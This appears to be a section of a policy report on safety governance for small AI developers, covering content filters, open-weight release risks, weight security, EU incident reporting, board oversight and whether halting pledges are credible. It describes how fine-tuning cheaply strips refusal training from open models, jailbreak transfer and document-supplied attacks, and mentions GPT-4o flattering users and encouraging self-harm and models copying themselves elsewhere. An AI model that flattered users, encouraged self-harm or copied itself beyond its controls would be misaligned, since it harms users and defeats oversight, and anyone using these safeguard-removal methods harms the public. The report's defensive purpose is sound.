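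Some small companies can check who their customers are more easily than large ones can. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes. A developer with 200 business customers could spend half an hour checking each one's company registration and intended use, or 100 hours in total. A startup with a free public chatbot can't do this, so it has to rely more on filters.

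A filter is usually a second, smaller model that screens what users send and what the main model replies. Few startups need to build their own. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) describes a filter with 3 billion parameters that anyone can download and use commercially. Most such models have fixed categories of harm, and changing them means retraining. With Shieldstral, a company writes its policy as a yes-or-no question, such as whether a message asks for help growing a dangerous pathogen. If the model's raw scores for "yes" and "no" are *y* and *n*, the company receives

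score = e^*y* / (e^*y* + e^*n*),

a number between 0 and 1. It can block messages above one score and merely record those above a lower one.

Shieldstral runs on a single graphics chip with 16GB of memory. A developer has to host it itself because Mistral doesn't offer it as an online service, according to *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral*. Even at the $2 an hour assumed earlier for a much more powerful H100, running one chip all year would cost about $17,500. Mistral (2026) also lists a separate moderation model that includes jailbreak detection as free.

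Mistral reports that Shieldstral matches or beats open filters up to seven times its size on text safety examples kept out of its training. It is harder to stop someone who rewords a request after every block. A company that adopts the filter should have its red team try to get past it with questions from the areas of biology or hacking that worry the company most.

Human review is much harder to scale down. Suppose a company handles 100,000 requests a day and its filter wrongly flags 1% of them. Reviewing those 1,000 false alarms at two minutes each would take 33 hours a day, the work of more than four people. A small company should let the filter block messages automatically and have someone examine only accounts with repeated flags or very high scores. It also needs to keep enough of its logs to recognise patterns, though some business customers will resist this.

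Withdrawing access is cheap and quick if someone has the authority to order it. A developer can suspend a customer, switch off a feature or return to an older version of the model. It can do much less about customers who run the model on their own servers, as many of Cohere's do.

### Why published weights are different

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which had more than 3 million downloads a month. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) uses the two cases to show why an open release is irreversible.

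Users can run an open-weight model without its filters, because the filters are separate programs. Refusal training is part of the weights, but further fine-tuning can remove it. Casper and colleagues report that people have made thousands of versions of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Most users don't need the skill to do this themselves. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out that one competent team can remove the protections and publish the result. They still recommend supplying a filter with the weights, since it can prevent accidents at honest companies and discourage casual misuse.

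The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that attackers may use an open-weight model to find flaws in similar closed ones. A company that releases a small model's weights and sells access to a larger model from the same family should test whether jailbreaks transfer between them.

Researchers have tried to make safeguards that resist fine-tuning. Their creators often report that these safeguards withstand thousands of training steps, each a small adjustment to the model's weights. According to Casper and colleagues, the best last for several hundred steps when other researchers attack them. An attacker might need only minutes and tens of dollars to test even a safeguard that survives thousands of steps. A small developer shouldn't base a release decision on such a safeguard.

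### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

A more promising approach is to remove dangerous material from the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models, some on ordinary data and some on data without text related to biological threats. Their strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious terms, about 8% of the main training data. A less strict version used a small classifier in the last stage of training to keep flagged documents that were harmless.

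The filtered models did as well as the others on unrelated tests. They also resisted relearning the missing biology through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after training could withstand.

The classifier used less than 1% as much computation as training. But the whole filtering run occupied 80 H100 chips for about a day and a half, which would cost about $5,800 at $2 per chip-hour. By the formula used earlier, training one of these models would cost about $26,000, so filtering was a noticeable expense. The cost of filtering depends on the amount of text, not the size of the model, so it would be a smaller share of the budget for a larger model trained on the same data.

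The attack that the models resisted was also cheap. Fine-tuning a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens takes 6 × (6.9 × 10^9) × (3 × 10^8), or about 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP. That is seven chip-hours, or $14. The attacker's main obstacle is therefore finding 300 million tokens of suitable text, and Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much of an obstacle this is.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues put the missing knowledge there, as a search tool might, the filtered models could use it. An attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied documents defeated every defence they tested.

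The results of filtering training data vary by subject and by how carefully the developer does it. Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI researchers found one version of filtering ineffective for gpt-oss. Filtering seems to work best when a developer removes a whole scientific field. It may be unsuitable for hacking knowledge, much of which defenders also need. A company that adapts someone else's model can benefit from filtering only if the original developer has already done it.

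### Attacking the model before release

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can fine-tune a private copy as an attacker would, so that it stops refusing and gets better at the dangerous task, and then repeat the capability tests. These tests are a much better guide to the capabilities the developer would be releasing than tests of the official version.

Few developers report testing their models' resistance to tampering. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, with published results from such a test before release. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that when OpenAI ran its assessment, gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on practical biology knowledge and troubleshooting. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI performed comparably. An open model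 can therefore nearly match a closed one on a skill that matters for weapons, while lacking the closed model's filters and monitoring.

Fine-tuning a dense 70-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens would take about 70 chip-hours and cost about $140. A defence that survives one attack may fail against another, so the developer should try several datasets and training settings. Computing for six runs would still cost less than $1,000, but collecting the data and paying a specialist to judge the answers would cost far more. A company that can't afford this should at least test a version trained not to refuse, which the testing budget in the previous section already includes. It must then guard or delete the modified copies, since they are more dangerous than the model it plans to release.

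### Opening access in stages

Z.ai, the Chinese developer formerly called Zhipu AI, delayed releasing the weights of its GLM-5.3 model by two weeks in August 2026 because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Z.ai had trained the model specifically to find such flaws. It gave selected security partners access during the delay, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports. It then published the weights under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them.

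A delay like this places little burden on a small company, and it gives defenders a chance to find and fix flaws before attackers have the same tool. But two weeks is only about ten working days, half the time considered adequate for most model evaluations under the EU's code. The protection ends once the weights are public, and many organisations take longer than two weeks to install security updates.

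Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.ai, propose a framework that sorts models into three zones. A developer may publish the weights of a "green" model, whose risk must be broadly acceptable even after malicious fine-tuning. The developer should restrict access to a "yellow" model or grant it gradually, and should suspend the release of a "red" one. The paper uses GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release.

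The green rule is a good one for small developers to copy because they can check it with the fine-tuning test just described. The yellow zone is weaker if gradual access always ends in full release, since the developer then only postpones the risk. A company that plans a staged release should say in advance which results would make it keep the weights private. Other labs are also adopting staged release. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* combines it with safety testing and support for defenders.

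A developer can also compromise between hosting a model and publishing it by keeping some of the model's layers on its own servers or tying the model to particular hardware. Casper and colleagues describe these options as slow, hard to deploy or not proven secure, so few small companies could use them yet.

### How much security against theft?

Someone who steals a hosted model's weights can run the model without the developer's filters and account checks. RAND, an American research organisation, defines five levels of security for model weights. Level 1 protects against amateurs and Level 2 against opportunistic professionals. According to METR's summary, Level 3 protects against most malicious actors and insiders, Level 4 against standard operations by the world's leading cyber organisations, and Level 5 against their top-priority operations.

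METR's template for small developers calls for roughly Level 3 security before a company develops a model that could help with chemical or biological weapons. For a model that could automate AI research, it calls for protection against the highest-priority operations of national hacking groups. A small company is unlikely to achieve that alone, so its realistic options are to stop or find a much larger partner.

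Signatories of the code's safety chapter choose their own security goal, but it must include protection against insiders and a defined outside attacker. In the text Zacherl reproduces, this attacker is comparable to about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. The attackers already have major hacking infrastructure but no access to the company. This is close to RAND's Level 3. Ten full-time attackers would probably outnumber the security staff of most small developers.

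Several of the code's measures are cheap for a company of any size, including requiring multi-factor authentication, installing updates promptly, encrypting the weights, keeping a list of every copy, and checking twice a year who has access. A startup may have an advantage, because five people with access are easier to supervise than 500. Regular attack exercises, secure hardware that protects weights while the model is running, and constant monitoring are much more expensive. A signatory may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same purpose, but it must justify the substitution to the AI Office.

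Small models are also easier to steal because their files are smaller. At two bytes per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16GB and fits on a memory stick. If a company limits outgoing data to 10GB a day, a thief could copy that model in two days, while a trillion-parameter model would take 200 days. A developer of small models should therefore rely more on restricting access than on limiting data transfers.

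### The security exemption

Many small signatories won't have to take any of these measures, because the code exempts a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download. Open-weight models are now so good that the exemption covers most of what small developers train. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged the open-weight model GLM-5.2 similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, a frontier model released six months earlier. A model weaker than GLM-5.2 should qualify, even if its training compute puts it in the systemic-risk tier.

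The downloadable model doesn't have to be safe, unlike the code's "safe reference model". The exemption therefore expands whenever someone releases the weights of a stronger model, even a dangerous one. When Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3, signatories with weaker models gained a new basis for claiming the exemption, although Z.ai had considered GLM-5.3 risky enough to delay.

The exemption still makes sense for theft, but an exempt model isn't necessarily safe. If the best downloadable model can help a novice make a weapon, a slightly weaker one may be able to as well. Its developer still has to test it, add safeguards and report incidents.

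The exemption also removes protections that have little to do with theft. The code's security measures include checking training data for signs of tampering and isolating models so that they can't copy themselves elsewhere. An intruder who secretly alters a company's model could harm its customers even if better models are available.

A small developer can also outgrow the exemption quickly. Magic's recent gains in training efficiency show how much a small team can improve from one model to the next. A company that outgrew the exemption after doing nothing about security would need to resist €1 million attacks almost immediately. Small developers should adopt the cheap measures from the start and plan for the others before training a model that might surpass the best open one.

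### When something goes wrong

Signatories with systemic-risk models must report serious incidents to the AI Office, and to national authorities where relevant. The deadline depends on the harm the model caused, directly or indirectly.

| Harm | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
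| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the company learns of its model's involvement, and a reasonable suspicion is enough to require a report. The code specifies "business days" elsewhere but not here, so weekends presumably count. A company that the code exempts from protecting its weights must still report their theft within five days.

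Suppose a 50-person company hears on Friday evening that someone used its coding agent to wreck a water utility's control system. The engineer on call saves the logs, suspends the account and looks for similar activity by other customers. A second person collects the information required for the first report: the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model's involvement and evidence for it, the company's response, and any advice for the authorities. If the logs support the claim that evening, the report is due on Sunday.

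The company may leave out facts it doesn't yet know, and reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing. The European Commission has published a form for these reports, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. The company must then send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report with the root cause within 60 days of resolving it. It must keep the records for at least five years.

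A developer below the systemic-risk tier could adopt the same deadlines voluntarily. It needs two people on a rota, a list of contacts and an address where outsiders can report problems. Thinking Machines Lab's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* is a useful model for the reporting address because it explains how to report a flaw and when the company will treat security research as authorised. A half-day rehearsal with five people would cost about $1,750 at the staff rate assumed earlier.

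A developer of an open-weight model has fewer ways to respond to an incident. It can warn users, publish a corrected version and ask hosting platforms to remove dangerous copies. As Tse and colleagues note, a corrected version helps only if the companies using the model choose to install it.

### What a cloud host can take over

Most small developers rent their computers, so they can leave part of this work to the host.

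| Task | What the host can do | What the developer still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Physical security | Guard the data centre and its hardware | Protect its own offices and laptops |
| Protecting weights | Provide encryption, key storage and access logs | Decide who has access and keep track of copies |
| Detecting intruders | Monitor for suspicious activity | Say what is unusual and act on alerts |
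| Misuse of the model | Preserve usage records and suspend accounts on request | Set the rules and judge whether a customer broke them |
| Incident reports | Supply technical evidence | Decide whether to report, and meet the deadline |

Monitoring is the task most worth outsourcing. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on watch at all times takes more than four full-time staff, or about $760,000 a year at the earlier rate. The code calls for a security team to watch for alerts but doesn't specify that the team must be in-house. A hosting provider or specialist firm can spread that cost over many customers.

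The developer should write its needs into its contract with the host, including that the host report suspected breaches within a day and provide a contact who answers at weekends. This matters most when customers reach the model through the host's marketplace, because the host may have the only usage records. The code's reporting deadline starts when the developer learns of the incident, so a host that is slow to report might not put the developer in breach of the code, but it would give the attacker more time to continue.

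## Who decides, and who can stop a release, in a small company

At a startup, the founder usually decides whether a model's test results and safeguards are good enough for release, and may also lead the research and own most of the shares. The EU's code of practice divides responsibility for severe risks into four roles, so that the person who wants to release a model isn't the only one judging it. Smaller companies may fill these roles with fewer people, which saves money but makes it easier for one person to control all four.

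### The four responsibilities in Measure 8.1

Measure 8.1, under the code's eighth commitment, sets out the roles and separates the executives who run a company from the people who supervise them, usually the board's non-executive members. In the text Zacherl reproduces, the code presumes that a signatory complies if it fills the roles as follows.

| Responsibility | Large company | SME or SMC |
|---|---|---|
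| Oversight: supervise how the company handles severe risks | A board committee, such as a risk committee, or an independent council | May rest mainly with one supervisory board member |
| Ownership: manage the risks and respond to incidents | Executives who run research or products, with parts delegated to their managers | The same |
| Support and monitoring: help with risk assessment and check how it is going | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who must not also run research or products | At least one executive with this task |
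| Assurance: tell the board whether the whole process is adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with an audit team and outside help as appropriate | The board periodically assesses the process itself |

The head of research is a sensible owner because they can change a training run or hold back a model. They also have the most reason to release it, so the code gives the other three roles to people with less at stake.

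Many large developers don't fully match the middle column either. Internal audit has been a profession since the 1930s, and its defining feature is that auditors report directly to the board (*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, 2025). But *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave seven of its twelve developers zero for internal audit, and the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) found frameworks that mention neither internal nor external audit.

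Under the lighter rules, a small company does not need a committee or an audit team. However, the board then holds two of the four roles, so it both supervises the process and judges whether its own supervision was good enough.

The monitoring rule is unclear for smaller companies. It bars a large company's monitor from also running research or products, but the sentence about smaller companies doesn't repeat that ban. Read literally, the rule might allow a startup's head of research to monitor their own work.

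The European Commission's October 2026 report on the eighth commitment concentrates on Measure 8.1 because that measure needs the most clarification. The report interprets it by its wording, legal context and purpose, and also considers two principles of EU law. Proportionality, which limits a burden to what the aim requires, supports letting a small company combine jobs. *Effet utile* favours readings that give a rule some practical effect. A monitor who checks only their own work achieves nothing, so this second principle is a good reason to choose someone outside research and products whenever the company has such a person, as a company of 40 people almost always does.

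The company has to describe in its safety framework how it allocates roles. It can use the report's checklist for this even if it has no systemic-risk model and the measure doesn't apply to it.

### A founder with three jobs

Tarn AI, the hypothetical 40-person lab from the earlier example, has to fill the four roles because its model is presumed to carry systemic risk and it signed the safety chapter. Its founder is chief executive and head of research, and holds 60% of the votes. The other two board members are a partner at the venture capital fund that invested in Tarn and an outside director who used to manage safety at a chemicals company. A chief operating officer runs finance, hiring and legal affairs.

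The founder is the natural owner of the risks. The operating officer should monitor them, since they don't run research or products. The outside director should have oversight. The investor is a worse choice for oversight because the fund gains from a fast release and can lose no more than its investment if the model causes a disaster. The board as a whole provides assurance, and the founder should abstain when it votes on the assessment.

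On paper, this satisfies the code. But everyone who is supposed to restrain the founder needs the founder's consent to keep their position. As chief executive, the founder can dismiss the operating officer, and as majority shareholder, the founder can usually vote the director off the board.

The director also depends on the founder for information. Naver's 2024 framework had a similar weakness, because a working group filtered what reached the board. Magic's rule that engineers report a crossed threshold directly to the board is better. Tarn could have its test software email every score to the director and the founder at the same time.

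The code requires management to oversee the allocation of staff, funds, information and computing power to the people responsible for risk. If the founder controls the chips, safety tests may have to wait until training is finished. Tarn's board could approve the testing budget once a year and let the operating officer spend it without asking again.

Giving one executive the final decision is not unusual. Under the policy METR quotes, OpenAI's chief executive or a designee makes all final release decisions and may accept any remaining risk. An internal advisory group first makes a recommendation, and OpenAI records the group's decision and reasoning. At Cohere, the chief scientist decides, though the chief executive could presumably take that power back.

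Tarn's founder could keep the final decision on releases and still give up some power. A shareholders' agreement could require the investor's consent to remove the outside director before the end of a fixed term. It could also let the director delay any release by 30 days, once per model, without anyone else's approval. Founders are much more likely to accept this kind of delay than a permanent veto, and 30 days is long enough to get a second opinion.

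### Substitutes for a risk department

Tarn could build a modest system of checks for about $64,000 a year, less than 1% of its payroll. The costs below are based on assumed amounts of time and the earlier rates of $3,500 a week for staff and $1,200 a day for outsiders.

| Measure | Time per year | Cost | Closest example at a small developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside director | 12 days | $14,400 | Magic's board must approve changes to its threshold |
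| Named responsible person | One day a week | $36,400 | A Magic employee is to report to the board every quarter |
| Outside adviser with a right to be consulted | 6 days | $7,200 | Magic takes expert advice before changing its threshold |
| Written release decision | 1 staff day | $700 | No clear example |
| Anonymous reporting to the director | 2 director days | $2,400 | G42's governance board investigates reports of non-compliance |
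| Whistleblower policy | 2 lawyer days | $2,400 | No clear example |
| Public changelog, and notice before weakening the policy | 1 staff day | $700 | No clear example |

There is very little public evidence of how these measures have worked at small developers. Magic delayed releasing the model that probably passed its threshold, which may mean that its board enforced the policy, or only that the product wasn't ready. A sound decision process doesn't guarantee that the rules it applies will stay in place. When Naver rewrote its framework in 2026, the board kept its final say, but the company removed the rule against deploying the most dangerous systems.

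Under METR's template, the responsible person makes sure that the company runs its evaluations on time, that testers make a good-faith effort to find out what the model can do, and that safeguards keep up with the model's abilities. At Tarn this would be the operating officer, who would need the outside adviser's help to judge a biology test.

The adviser's right to be consulted should mean that Tarn can't release a model until the adviser has replied in writing or has had, say, ten working days to do so. Startups often pay advisers in shares, but Tarn should pay this one in cash, because shares would give the adviser a reason to approve every release.

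A written record of the release decision needs only one or two pages to cover the scores, the thresholds, the adviser's opinion, any objections and the founder's reasons for going ahead. Signatories with systemic-risk models must keep track of key risk decisions anyway, in case the AI Office asks. The record can't stop a bad release, but it makes it harder for the founder to claim later that nobody raised a concern.

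Anonymous reporting is difficult in a small company. If only six people at Tarn have seen a test result, anyone who reports that it was hidden must be one of those six. Anthropic's 2025 policy let staff report anonymously to its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy. At Tarn, reports should go to the outside director, who can ask about the problem during a routine review without revealing that anyone complained.

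**Whistleblower protection.** EU law generally requires an internal reporting channel only at companies with 50 or more workers, so Tarn doesn't need one. The law still protects its staff from retaliation if they report a suspected breach of the AI Act. That protection may not cover a report that Tarn broke a voluntary promise in its framework, so Tarn's policy should explicitly protect staff who make such a report.

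The code's examples of a healthy risk culture include telling workers about the whistleblower policy every year and not retaliating against those who give the authorities well-founded information about severe risks. Retaliation includes dismissal, lawsuits and bad performance reviews. Anthropic promised not to use non-disparagement agreements (which forbid people to criticise a company) to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public. Tarn could make the same promise for free, and add that nobody will lose share options for raising such a concern.

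**Notice of changes.** Under METR's template, the public learns of a change only on the day it takes effect. Tarn could instead announce any change that weakens its policy 30 days in advance, and apply it only to models it hasn't started testing. The founder then couldn't raise a threshold to clear a finished model that had exceeded it. Changes that tighten the policy could take effect immediately.

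### Can a startup keep a promise to halt?

Of the twelve frameworks METR compared, nine have conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development, but these commitments vary a lot. Microsoft says it will pause both development and deployment if it finds a risk it can't sufficiently mitigate. NVIDIA refers to "mechanisms to pause development when necessary", which leaves it free to decide when a pause is necessary.

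xAI has numerical limits for release. Its model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on an internal biology and chemistry test, and must be dishonest less than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. Anyone with the results could tell whether xAI had kept to these limits, although a model that was dishonest 49% of the time would pass the second one.

At least two of these promises no longer exist. Naver dropped its promise when it replaced its framework. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. An executive said it made little sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". A board member described the new policy as more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

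Anthropic's reason applies less well to a small developer, which has no lead to lose by stopping. A small developer's main problem is that it may run out of money. Suppose Tarn has $8 million in the bank. It spends about $600,000 a month on staff and $200,000 on everything else, and earns $200,000 from an older model. The time it has left is

cash ÷ (monthly costs − monthly revenue) = 8 ÷ (0.8 − 0.2) ≈ 13 months.

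If raising new money takes six months, and investors want to see the new model on sale first, Tarn can delay the release by seven months at most, so a halt of unknown length could bankrupt it.

The threat of a penalty doesn't solve this problem, because a limited company's shareholders can lose no more than they invested. If keeping the pledge would bankrupt Tarn, they lose everything by keeping it, so even an enormous fine for breaking it can't make them worse off, and the breach might go unnoticed. This is the main reason to doubt an open-ended halting pledge from a one-product startup, even if its founder wrote it sincerely.

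The pledge is more believable if the company can end the halt itself. Magic's halt would last only until its dangerous-capability tests were ready, and a company could prepare basic tests in a couple of months for roughly the $63,000 in the earlier budget. G42's pause would last until its security was good enough. At the higher levels, that security must resist state-supported thieves, so a startup that copied G42's wording might never be able to restart.

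A company can also keep a promise to halt more easily if it has something else to sell. The halt in METR's template covers improvements to the general capabilities of a model and of any other model at least as capable. The company could still sell and maintain its weaker models, or adapt someone else's open-weight model for customers, as Arcee did before it trained its own. A startup that promises to halt should explain in its framework how it would pay its staff in the meantime, and readers shouldn't rely on the promise if it can't.

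### Narrower promises

Most of what a full halt is supposed to achieve is also possible with smaller promises that a startup could survive keeping.

| Promise | Cost to Tarn | Could outsiders see a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Delay release by 30 days after a score above the threshold | About $600,000 of its cash | Yes, if Tarn publishes the dates |
| Sell only to vetted customers | Some of the new model's revenue | Sometimes, for instance if a stranger gets access |
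| Keep the weights private | The users and publicity an open release would bring | Yes |
| No larger training run until safeguards are ready | Nothing until it can afford a larger run | Rarely |
| Stop all development of the model | Possibly the whole company | Rarely |

A short delay is the easiest commitment to believe because companies already delay releases for ordinary reasons. Z.ai's two-week delay before publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 shows that a commercial developer will sometimes delay a release for safety. But a delay only helps if the company uses the time, and a dangerous model may still be dangerous when the delay ends.

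Tarn should therefore combine the first three promises. If a score exceeds the threshold, Tarn waits 30 days while the adviser examines the results. If the adviser isn't satisfied, Tarn sells the model only to vetted customers through its own servers and keeps the weights private until the problem is fixed. This brings in some revenue, so the founder has less reason to break the promise as money runs low. If the model is too dangerous even for vetted customers, or if its theft would be a catastrophe, Tarn would have to keep it offline or delete it.

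A promise not to train a larger model doesn't constrain Tarn at first, because it can't afford to train one. At the price assumed earlier, its last training run cost about $12 million in computing, more than it now has. The promise will start to constrain Tarn when investors offer money for a bigger model, so Tarn should tell them about it before they invest. Directors can more easily defend a delay to shareholders who knew about the policy when they bought their shares.

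Tarn also shouldn't define "larger" by compute alone. With efficiency gains like Magic's, a company could train a far more capable model and still keep its promise about compute. A better rule would forbid further training meant to raise a model's general capabilities after it exceeds a threshold, until the safeguards are ready.

### When the company changes hands

Inflection AI, a Californian startup known for its chatbot Pi, made voluntary safety commitments at the White House in July 2023. The following March, Microsoft hired two of Inflection's three founders and most of its roughly 70 staff. Microsoft reportedly paid about $650 million, mostly for a licence to Inflection's models. Inflection continued under a new chief executive and turned to selling AI to businesses.

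Two months later it signed the Seoul commitments, which included a promise to publish a safety framework. By then it had lost most of the people who could have written one and carried it out. It had not published one by the end of 2025, perhaps because it no longer built frontier models.

Microsoft licensed Inflection's models and hired its staff without buying the company, so Inflection's commitments remained with Inflection. The case shows how a company can lose its ability to keep a promise while the promise formally stays in place. Microsoft had also signed the Seoul commitments and later published its own framework, but another company hiring the staff might have had no safety policy at all. The case isn't evidence that frameworks fail after a takeover, since Inflection had no framework to abandon.

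In an ordinary takeover, the buyer acquires the whole company and must still honour its contracts, but it can rewrite a voluntary policy immediately. A developer that wants a promise to survive a sale should therefore put it in customer contracts. This works best for promises customers care about, such as notice before the company removes a safeguard, and less well for promises about biological weapons, which few customers would insist on including.

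The company can also treat transferring a model's weights as a release. Before selling or licensing the weights, it would run its usual tests and check that the recipient can protect the model at least as well as the company does. For a model above a threshold, the sale agreement could require the buyer to keep the existing safeguards until it has tested the model itself. The founder is well placed to ask for this before signing but has little influence afterwards.

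Losing staff can do similar damage even if the company isn't sold. If the responsible person leaves Tarn, its tests may stop without anyone outside noticing. The framework should name a deputy, and Tarn should announce within a month who has taken over. If nobody has, the company should stop releasing more capable models until it fills the post. A small company can tolerate this halt because it can fill the post by hiring someone or reassigning an employee.

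Bankruptcy is harder to plan for. The weights may be the most valuable thing a failed startup owns, and an administrator may sell them to raise money for its creditors. Where the code's security measures apply, they continue until the company publishes the weights or securely deletes them, but a bankrupt company may have no staff left to carry them out. While it still has money, a developer with a dangerous model should choose someone to delete the weights or check a buyer's security, and pay that person in advance.

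## Whether outsiders can check a small developer's pledges

If Tarn publishes its release dates, outsiders can check whether it waited the 30 days it promised, but they couldn't tell whether the founder left the operating officer free to run the safety tests. Most frameworks contain promises of both kinds. To rely on a promise, a customer or regulator needs to know what evidence a breach would leave and who could see it.

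### Who could notice a broken pledge

The table below groups pledges from real policies and agreements by the access an outsider would need to check them. Some companies have since changed their pledges.

| Who can check | Pledge | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone | Seoul signatories will publish a safety framework by February 2025 | See whether the document exists |
| Anyone with the model | xAI's model will be dishonest less than half the time on the MASK benchmark | Run the benchmark |
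| Auditor or regulator with access | Cohere will have a programme to detect insider threats | Inspect the programme and its records |
| Auditor or regulator with access | Magic will halt development if a model passes its coding threshold before its danger tests are ready | Compare training records with the dates of the tests |
| Auditor or regulator with access | OpenAI will have safeguards in place while developing its most dangerous models, even if it never releases them | Examine how staff use the model internally |
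| Auditor or regulator with access | Anthropic will fully reassess its models after a fourfold rise in effective compute | Examine records of training compute |
| Nobody at present | NVIDIA has "mechanisms to pause development when necessary" | No agreed event would count as a breach |

Outsiders can check test scores most reliably when the weights are public, since a developer can change a hosted model without notice.

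Even an auditor with full access couldn't check NVIDIA's pledge, because the policy doesn't define "necessary". A pledge that a company "may consider" pausing is weaker still, because the company keeps it even if it never considers pausing.

Most of the twelve frameworks assessed in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* use such wording for important actions, including pauses in development. Many also promise to develop safeguards later instead of naming them in advance. All twelve scored below 25% for defining how much risk the company would accept, often because they did not define words like "severe" in measurable terms. The researchers conclude that the frameworks may work better as internal tools than as a way for outsiders to hold companies to account.

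Some vagueness is reasonable, because a company can't foresee every situation in which it might need to pause. But it can leave the decision open and still make a checkable promise about how it will decide. For example, it could promise that if a model scores above 15% on BioLP-Bench, the chief executive will decide within ten working days whether to pause, and will publish the decision with reasons. An outsider who sees a published score of 18% would then know when to expect a decision. Ayobami (2025) goes further in *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, proposing that regulators set the required action for each level of risk.

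### How far companies kept their 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on subjects such as red-teaming, the security of model weights and public reporting. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for public evidence that all sixteen had kept their commitments.

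The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company gave access to its model weights only to staff who needed it. They used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The groups in the table overlap, and the last average is calculated from the companies' individual scores.

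| Group | Average score |
|---|---|
| Seven companies that signed in July 2023 | 69.0% |
| Eight companies that signed in September 2023 | 44.6% |
| Six members of the Frontier Model Forum | 74.4% |
| Cohere, Inflection AI and Stability AI | 38.9% |

The July signatories scored 24 points more than the September ones, but Nvidia, IBM and Salesforce all signed in September, so this isn't simply a gap between large and small companies. Six of the seven July signatories are the Forum's members, and the seventh, Inflection, scored 37%. The clearest small model developers on the list are Cohere, Inflection and Stability AI, a British company known for image generators. All three scored much lower than the frontier labs but higher than Apple.

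Some companies also got points on indicators that didn't apply to them. Four indicators concern watermarks and similar labels for images and audio, and companies that didn't generate either could satisfy them automatically. Cohere, which made text models, got all four. It satisfied 9 of the other 26 indicators, or 35%.

A score of zero on an indicator means the researchers found too little public evidence. It doesn't prove that the company broke its commitment. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, so a company could have met the others without publishing evidence of it. This limitation matters most for model weight security, where the average score was 17% and eleven companies scored zero. The eleven included all three small developers, but also Meta, Nvidia and Apple.

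A company has good reason not to describe its defences in detail, but some disclosure is evidently possible, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three security indicators. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies could publish a report six months after making a commitment, listing what they have done to fulfil each part. A small developer could write a two-page report of this kind in a day or two. If it is already doing the work, the report might close much of its gap with the larger companies.

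### The latest AI Safety Index and two late model cards

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, grades nine leading companies on 37 indicators. Seven outside experts assigned the grades, using public evidence up to 3 June and a survey that five of the companies answered. Anthropic had the highest overall grade, a C+. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed, and Mistral came last.

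The Index, which covers much more than whether companies keep their promises, shows that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to a danger line. Openly changing a pledge is more honest than secretly breaking it, but it does little for anyone who relied on the original. Mistral and Z.ai, which signed the Seoul commitments, had still not published a framework by June 2026.

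The Future of Life Institute cannot independently verify what companies report, so it has to assume their official reports are truthful. A company that invented good test results might therefore get a better grade than one that admitted to having run few tests.

Outsiders could see without a scorecard that xAI had released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card. A model card is the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities, limits and test results, and xAI had promised at the Seoul summit to report such information publicly. Researchers at rival labs criticised the omission, and xAI published a card about six weeks after the release.

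Ayobami points out that Google had a similar lapse that spring, when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. Google published one a few weeks later. The Seoul commitments set no deadline for these reports, so both companies could argue that they had kept their promise. A small developer can avoid this ambiguity by promising to publish each model's card on the day of release.

### Do small developers break more pledges, or do fewer people watch them?

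These sources don't establish how often small developers break their pledges, because the public record can overstate or understate the rate. Suppose a small developer breaks 20% of its pledges and outsiders notice one in ten of those breaches, while a large lab breaks 10% and outsiders notice half. The public would then know that the small developer broke 2% of its pledges and the large lab 5%, even though the small developer breaks its pledges twice as often.

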